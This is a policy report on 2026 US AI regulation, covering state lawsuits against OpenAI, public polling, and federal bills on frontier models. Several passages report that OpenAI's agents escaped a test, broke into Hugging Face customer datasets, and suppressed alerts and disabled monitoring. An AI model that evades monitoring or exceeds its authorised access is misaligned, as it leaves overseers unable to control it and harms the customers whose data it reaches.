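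California's suit of 16 November was different because Bonta built it around the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier he had praised OpenAI's response to a teenager's death, but he now called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of deceiving the public about its safety practices, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He also alleged that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri replied that Bonta had singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

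Bonta's public nuisance claim may be hard to prove. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community, and pollution is the usual example. Hugging Face said OpenAI's agents had gained access to five customer datasets but no other customer-facing systems, according to Xinhua. Bonta's argument therefore depends largely on what the agents might do next. His deception claim is more conventional, because he can compare the company's public statements with what it told his investigators.

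| Date in 2026 | State | Main subject | Orders requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | ChatGPT's effects on users, especially minors | Limits on collecting data from children under 13 |
| 28 September | Florida, in the same case | Minors and rogue agents | No new models without independent guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT |
| 14 October | Eight states, separately | Minors, vulnerable adults and rogue agents | Changes to ChatGPT; in some cases, limits on self-improving models |
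| 16 November | California | Rogue agents | Changes to OpenAI's practices |

### Why attorneys general could act

An attorney general can file a lawsuit without a legislative majority. Daniel Perez stopped DeSantis's bill in Florida by declining to hold a vote, but he had no such power over Uthmeier. In Congress, child-safety bills had support from both parties but still stalled between the two chambers. The White House persuaded legislators in several states to drop or narrow bills, but there is no record of it persuading an attorney general to drop a case against an AI company.

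The attorneys general also already had laws they could use. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, usually in broad terms. Florida's act covers "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade, and courts must interpret those words liberally. Such laws made it hard for the coalition to block the suits in advance. Even the House moratorium of 2025 would have left them in force. Under the compromise between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, however, OpenAI might have been able to argue that the suits placed too heavy a burden on AI.

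Attorneys general also had political reasons to sue. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and a lawsuit on behalf of children is easy to explain in a campaign. Such lawsuits also let Republicans confront a technology company without criticising Trump, which may be why so many Republican attorneys general sued after Republican legislators had given way to the White House.

Child-safety advocates and state attorneys general had a successful precedent in the litigation over social media. In August 2026, Fortune reported, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state and required stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has also called for industry-wide rules, so the lawsuits may be giving companies a reason to support regulation that also binds their rivals.

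Lawsuits are a poor substitute for safety rules in other ways. The Meta cases took almost three years, while OpenAI released several generations of models in less time. A court usually acts after someone has been harmed, and its orders bind only the defendant. Deception claims also depend on what a company has promised, so an attorney general has fewer statements to challenge when a developer says little about safety.

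### Effects on frontier rules

Child safety probably drew attention away from frontier models in Congress and in state legislatures, as with the narrowed bills in Tennessee and Nebraska. Trump's proposed exemption for child safety offered legislators something popular to pass while leaving frontier laws exposed to preemption. Blackburn's talks with the White House risked the same outcome.

But the two causes do not always compete. California passed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same session, and Newsom signed both. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's frontier bill failed even after he added child protection to it, and his separate bill on companion chatbots failed too. White House opposition and the views of each state's leaders seem to have mattered more than whether legislators had another AI issue to work on.

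Child-safety work helped attorneys general respond when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because officials who had begun with chatbots already had lawyers, evidence and legal theories to use. Florida's June complaint mentions human extinction in a single paragraph, as one of the dangers that made ChatGPT a defective product. By September the state was asking a court to stop new models. At least five of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter about the break-in. The attack probably mattered more than child safety, since California could base a whole case on it without mentioning children.

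The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models, and that claim covers both kinds of harm. The remedies overlap much less. Parental controls and break reminders may protect teenagers, but they don't contain an agent that has escaped from a test. If the eight states settled for better child protections, OpenAI could end their lawsuits without changing how it develops frontier models.

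## What the polls measured

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. That result does not show which AI laws they would support. Politicians and reporters tend to conflate four questions: whether government should regulate AI, whether the states may do it, whether development should slow down, and whether people trust the companies or the government. Someone can want strict rules, prefer that the federal government write them, and doubt that it will write them well.

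### Whether government should regulate AI

Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% thought guardrails were very important and 17% somewhat important. By 86% to 9%, respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

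Support was nearly as high in 2025, when Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in technology. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup's partner worries about losing the technology race, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents chose the rules.

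A plainer question produced a smaller majority. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Its *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65% answered too little, 26% about right and 8% too much. Only 53% of Republicans answered too little, compared with 77% of Democrats.

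A June poll of 2,585 registered voters for The Center Square, a news site, found that just 45% thought there was too little regulation. About a fifth of respondents gave no view, compared with 1% in Annenberg's survey. Leaving out the undecided raises the figure to 56%, which accounts for about half the gap between the two polls.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters with questions that included arguments against regulation. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents still preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Advocacy groups may choose questions that favour their position, but this result is close to those of Gallup and Quinnipiac.

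### Whether the states may do it

The polls that opponents of preemption could cite most directly came from the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank that had itself campaigned against preemption. In June 2025, shortly before the Senate vote, the institute and the polling company YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about the moratorium. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports that 55% opposed it, 18% favoured it and 27% were unsure.

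The pollsters asked again in November, when Steve Scalise was trying to use the defence bill to preempt state AI laws. The new question was whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% opposed this and 19% supported it. Some opponents may have disliked the use of a military bill more than preemption itself.

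By contrast, when Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should "take the lead" on regulating AI, 52% of respondents chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Among Republicans, whose politicians often defend states' rights, also only 15% chose the states.

Both sides can therefore claim a margin of about three to one. The answers are compatible, because a voter may want Congress to lead without wanting it to stop the states in the meantime, which is roughly Marsha Blackburn's position. The coalition could cite Annenberg's result to argue for a national standard, but the result does not show support for the moratorium, which contained no such standard.

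### Whether development should slow down

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. They found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Fox News poll in January, 59% of voters had said "too quickly", according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

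People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow the development of powerful systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

Support for a halt also depends on the alternative. In the summer of 2025 the survey company Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 67% favoured the idea and 16% opposed it. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. But when the only alternative to a temporary ban was no rules at all, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Most people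 seem willing to accept a halt if they can't have standards.

Any lasting slowdown would probably require an agreement with other countries, and the parties disagree about whether to seek one. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon later disagreed on stage along similar lines.

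### Trust in companies and the government

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly, The Next Web (2026) reported. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans were, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), probably because they were thinking of the government in office.

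Neither party had an advantage on AI in the AP-NORC poll, in which 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

This distrust is a particular problem for voluntary commitments. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,690 adults. In that survey, 43% thought that rules the industry drafts for itself were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. The survey also found that 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before deployment. People who trust neither the companies nor the government may see an outside reviewer as the least bad option.

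### Children, China and the "patchwork"

A survey for FIRE, a free-speech group, shows how easily a question's wording can lead to opposite conclusions. Of the voters surveyed, 77% agreed that protecting free speech should be the government's main priority in making AI laws, but 74% said protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech. At least half of them must have given both answers.

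In the dispute over state laws, the coalition preferred to talk about China and a "patchwork" of rules, and its opponents about children. A week after the House passed the moratorium, Common Sense Media released a poll with the firm Echelon Insights. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) called the measure a ban on "state AI safety laws". That description was no more neutral than "patchwork", since few state AI laws were safety rules.

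Questions about safeguards produce larger margins than questions about which government should act. The Institute for Family Studies titled its report on a September 2025 poll *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards by a 9-to-1 Margin* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). Its two polls on blocking state laws, one before the September poll and one after it, produced margins of three to one.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and told them that stricter AI rules might cause the United States to lose its lead over China. A majority still preferred stricter rules, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

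People care about the race with China when a pollster asks about it separately. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead was important, and 81% thought safety should come before innovation. The poll did not show how people ranked safety against competition with China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The AP-NORC poll gives a better idea of this. In that poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

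These comparisons are rough because the pollsters questioned different people at different times. A more reliable test would randomly split one sample and ask one half about children and the other about China.

### Jobs and data centres

Americans became more worried about AI as it began to affect their own lives. Pew Research Center's *Young Adults Concerned About AI* (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about it in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in April 2025 most people already expected AI to cut jobs, but workers did not expect to lose their own. By March 2026 seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, roughly as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

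Opposition to data centres grew quickly too. In Annenberg's survey ending in March 2026, 49% opposed new ones in their area. By July the figure was 61%, including 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). Quinnipiac measured a rise from 65% in March to 72% in September. Yet demand for AI regulation stayed level in Annenberg's surveys while opposition to data centres rose, so anger about data centres had not made people keener to regulate AI itself.

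The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. A Gallup survey in March found 71% opposed, far above Annenberg's figure, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup, unlike Annenberg, specified that the data centre would support AI. Opposition also varies with distance. When Stockton University surveyed New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in their state and 65% in their own town, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*.

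Much of the opposition to data centres was about money. In a late October survey by the firm TrueDot, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harm from AI. FiftyPlusOne reported that in another poll, nearly a third of people who supported a local data centre changed their minds if it would add $5 a month to household costs. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without regulating any AI model by making companies pay for their own power, as Josh Hawley proposed.

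### How much AI counted in the vote

Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice, not the voter's opinion on it. Inflation has been Americans' top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, so AI did not come first in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reported that voters were willing to vote against candidates over AI. But people who say this when a pollster asks about AI may not think of AI when they vote.

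Figures from surveys around the November election ranged from 1% to 56%, depending on the question. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and the Cygnal figure comes from Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

| Survey | What it measured | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
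| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Lundry |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI was among the most important issues | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Data-centre construction was extremely important | 30% | EconoTimes |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, late October | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% | Lundry |
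| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The higher figures for AI are less striking next to those for other issues. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% named the economy, more than twice the share who named AI.

TrueDot randomly split its 1,952 registered voters into two equal groups to test the effect of question wording. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. Many people apparently say an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster makes it easy to say it didn't.

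OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and stood to benefit from a low number. But the survey's random split was a sound method, and Cygnal, a Republican firm, also found AI at the bottom of its list. Cygnal's respondents still included AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

### Republican voters and Trump's policy

A president loses little by ignoring what a majority wants on an issue if few of those people change their votes over it. Republican voters are the best test of this, because Trump depends on them and many disagreed with him about AI.

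| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 79% | Public Citizen |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% | Labow |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | 87% | 78% | 62% | Lundry |

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for government security reviews. Eight days later the AI Policy Institute began asking likely voters about a formal review process, and 64% of Republicans supported it (Star-Telegram, 2026). In September Trump again chose voluntary measures, in an agreement with AI companies.

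There is little sign that this lost Trump Republican votes. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, close to the 30% overall approval that Pew found in the same weeks (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). People may simply have been judging his AI policy by what they thought of him.

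Trump was also not defying his whole party, since 46% of Republicans in Annenberg's survey thought the government had regulated AI enough or too much. Low turnout among supporters of regulation is less likely to explain why he was free to act, because Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that voters favoured government regulation more than non-voters did.

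In Congress, the low salience of AI was less of an obstacle to defeating the moratorium than it is to passing a federal safety law. Opponents of the moratorium did not need strong public pressure in July 2025 because they only had to persuade enough senators to remove one provision. Supporters of a safety law would have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president, and a majority that votes mainly on the cost of living gives legislators little reason to try.

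Politicians responded more to data centres, which voters could see and, in some places, vote against directly. According to Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several Democratic campaigns, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mills reported that Mamo, speaking at a *Newsweek* webinar after the election, took this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling.

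## Federal bills and the White House accord in 2026

Members of both parties wrote bills on frontier models in 2026, but Congress passed none of them. The leading bills would have put duties on developers and overridden state laws, so they drew opposition both from those who objected to the duties and from those who objected to preemption. Trump had begun his term by repealing Biden's safety-testing rule, but in June 2026 he asked developers to submit new models for review. Ten days later, his Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two new models.

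### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

Trump's December order had told his advisers to recommend a preemption law to Congress. The White House (2026) published the recommendation on 20 March as a seven-part framework. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would lose all power to regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They also could not penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model. States would keep their zoning laws, their rules on government use of AI and their generally applicable laws.

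The framework offered little on frontier safety in return. It did not recommend requiring developers to test models, report incidents or hire auditors, and it advised Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. National security agencies would need enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and would consult the companies building them. A law that followed this advice closely would have replaced the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act with consultations.

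The populists had more success with their other causes. The White House asked for parental controls, age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It suggested a federal right against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and it wanted to keep data centres from raising household electricity bills.

But the exemption for state child-safety laws was unclear. In December Trump had exempted child safety as a topic, whereas the framework protected "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A court might have decided that California's SB 243 did not qualify, because it applies only to companion chatbots. Another passage in the framework, however, mentions "particular laws to protect children", which suggests that SB 243 would qualify.

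Marsha Blackburn had released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. She presented it as a way to write Trump's December order into law and said Trump had asked her for it (Mitchell, 2026, *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*). When The Daily Signal asked whether the White House supported the draft, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators".

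The White House had good reason to be cautious because much of the draft contradicted its policy. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) compares the two. The White House wanted the courts to decide whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works, while Blackburn's draft would have declared that unauthorised training is not "fair use", the exception that permits some copying. The White House also warned against open-ended liability, but the draft would have let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over harms ranging from death to psychological anguish. It would also have repealed Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

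Her draft also had narrower preemption. It expressly exempted generally applicable state laws, and its section on children's online safety let states set stronger protections for minors than the federal ones.

The draft offered something to each populist faction. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI, audits for political bias and a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. Mike Davis, who had attacked the moratorium as "amnesty", endorsed the draft, according to Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Its breadth also gave AI companies, social media platforms and free-market conservatives separate reasons to oppose it.

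By June the White House was offering to support parts of Blackburn's programme in exchange for preemption. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) lists these parts as the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Free-speech groups objected. None of the three measures concerned frontier models.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sponsor an AI bill that would preempt state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she agreed because of the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced that spring. On 4 June they released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more supporters from each party.

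The draft bill's duties on large developers resembled those in SB 53. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes the same revenue threshold and the same incident-reporting deadlines, along with a requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework.

But the draft was stricter than SB 53 in three ways. It restored the independent audits that legislators in California and New York had removed, and the auditors would judge both whether a company's safety framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The maximum fine was $1 million per day instead of per violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. And the whistleblower rules covered all employees and contractors, not just safety staff.

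The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors, and each large developer would hire one. Nobody could sue an auditor over losses caused by a model it had audited, which would weaken its incentive to be strict. However, CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quoted J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, who doubted that the government would have enough staff to enforce the rules and said that without enough staff the bill was "just words on paper". The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029, but Congress would have to approve the spending separately.

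State attorneys general could also enforce the rules, but the Washington Examiner reported that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. State enforcement would therefore depend partly on the Justice Department, which had sided with xAI against Colorado and Minnesota that year.

In exchange, the draft would override any state law specifically targeting the development of AI models. The preemption would expire after three years and would not apply to general laws, common law or laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document in which Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. It would also override California's AB 2013, a law on training data that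 xAI was still trying to block in court, and part of SB 942, the state's law on watermarks for AI content.

Prominent safety groups turned down the offer, although on paper it was the best the coalition's opponents had received. The opponents would have given up the three frontier safety laws and some California transparency rules for three years in exchange for stricter national rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would keep states from dealing with new harms as the technology changed. His group was already advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits and the attention to loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts".

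Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, went further. She said the bill traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". This was unfair, because the bill exempted laws on the use of AI and added audits that neither California nor New York required. But the line between developing AI and using it is not always clear. If a state required chatbots to avoid certain conversations with children, a company could argue that the law regulated how it trained the model, and a court would have to decide.

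The other objections came from several directions:

- Randi Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who lead unions of teachers and flight attendants, gave the bill a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.
- NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that "aggressive" audits could expose companies' trade secrets.
- Chip Roy, a hardline Republican from Texas, said federal preemption was a "non-starter".

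Removing preemption would have satisfied Roy and most of the safety groups but taken away the industry's main reason to accept the duties. Weaker duties might have pleased NetChoice but given Democrats even less reason to override state laws.

Obernolte formally introduced a version of the bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with five co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The act kept the audits and the three-year preemption. Two months later, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

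### Two Senate proposals

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill without preemption in September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan made the same sum their maximum penalty.

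Under the ban on release, a developer would have to take part in the programme, but its model would not have to pass any test. A company that cooperated fully could still release a model that the programme had reported to be dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the results mainly as evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licences. The programme would also study ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

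The bill also reflects Hawley's concern for workers. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes serious erosion of healthy labour markets alongside sabotage and deception by AI systems. Some of the definitions are too loose to be useful. For example, an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" counts as a loss of control, which would cover a chatbot that wrote 600 words when asked for 500.

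The bill did not preempt state laws, so safety groups had no reason to object on that ground, but the coalition also had little to gain from it. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

By then Cruz was negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

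A power to block models would go further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It resembles the ban on risky releases in SB 1047, the California bill that the coalition fought hardest in 2024. Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium, so his discussing such a power shows how much the debate had changed. But the negotiators had published no text, and Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed person, so some of the terms may have been bargaining positions.

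The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak.

Supporters of testing also disagreed about which department should handle it. Hawley chose the Energy Department and classified tests, which suit research on weapons. Trahan preferred the Commerce Department because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

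| Proposal | Main duties on developers | Enforcer | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March 2026) | Protections for minors; none specific to frontier models | Existing agencies | State laws on AI development and other "undue burdens" |
| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Reasonable care in chatbot design; liability for harm; federal evaluation of advanced systems | Federal Trade Commission, Energy Department, attorneys general and private lawsuits | Limited; general state laws survive |
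| Obernolte–Trahan (June 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | State laws on AI development, for three years |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (September 2026) | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, which could block releases; testing body undecided | Yes; details unpublished |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 (September 2025) | Submit models for government testing before release | Energy Department | None |

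### Warnings and refusals in September

In early September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings revived several stalled proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

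Trump answered in a social media post on 14 September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and comparing it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that could bankrupt them. He said that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and that data centres would become the greatest engine of economic growth in history.

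In another post that day, quoted by Roll Call, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He rejected new laws without giving up control over the industry, claiming that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters the next day that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and could slow down if they wished. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the United States would lose its lead over China. None of the five proposals in the table included such a moratorium. His suggestion that companies could slow down voluntarily also ignored their main difficulty, which is that a company acting alone may fall behind its competitors. A law that applied to all of them would reduce that problem at home, but it would not restrain Chinese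 developers.

Johnson, who controlled which bills reached the House floor, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in publicly urging House leaders to act immediately, but the appeal did not change the schedule (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

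Senate leaders were less dismissive, but they moved no faster. Thune wondered whether his bill with Klobuchar would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He was now unsure whether he could get support from both parties. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium, disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax. But he still wanted the industry to write its own rules first, after which Congress could turn some into law.

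Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate after a crisis, as it did in 2021 and 2022 when it passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. President Biden supported and signed those laws, but the president in 2026 denied that there was a crisis and could veto any AI safety bill.

Some senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board, and Cruz objected. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a request by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, to pass a kill-switch bill. These defeats therefore do not show how many senators opposed either bill.

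Paul's objection helps explain why the majority that removed the moratorium could not pass a safety law. He was one of the Republicans who disliked the moratorium in 2025, and he could join Hawley and the Democrats against preemption. But a senator who doesn't want Washington to interfere with the states may not want it to interfere with companies either, and Paul was unlikely to support a new federal power to shut down AI models.

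Democrats kept writing proposals in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft to help people sue AI developers, and Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day. As the minority party, Democrats could not bring either proposal to a vote.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The White House could act without any of these votes. On 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he signed it without a public ceremony. The order created a clearinghouse for information on cyber threats and told federal agencies to strengthen their defences. It also invited developers to let the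 government review "covered frontier models" before release.

Biden's order required developers to share their safety test results, while Trump's only asked them to, so PPC Land overstates the similarity when it describes the new order as a "full circle" from Trump's repeal of Biden's 17 months earlier. The signed order was also milder than the version Trump postponed in May. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), disclaimed any licensing requirement.

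On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, the rules that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, because developers now had reason to think the government could stop a release if they did not cooperate.

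David Sacks had feared this outcome in May, and it took ten days to happen. The coalition had argued for two years that state laws would slow American companies down. No state had ever taken a frontier model off the market when the federal government did so under a president who opposed AI regulation.

Export controls have some advantages over a new safety law. The Commerce Department could act within days, while Congress had spent months on drafts. If a new model could help foreign hackers break into critical systems, withdrawing it quickly might prevent serious damage. The department also reversed its decision after 19 days, which limited the harm to Anthropic.

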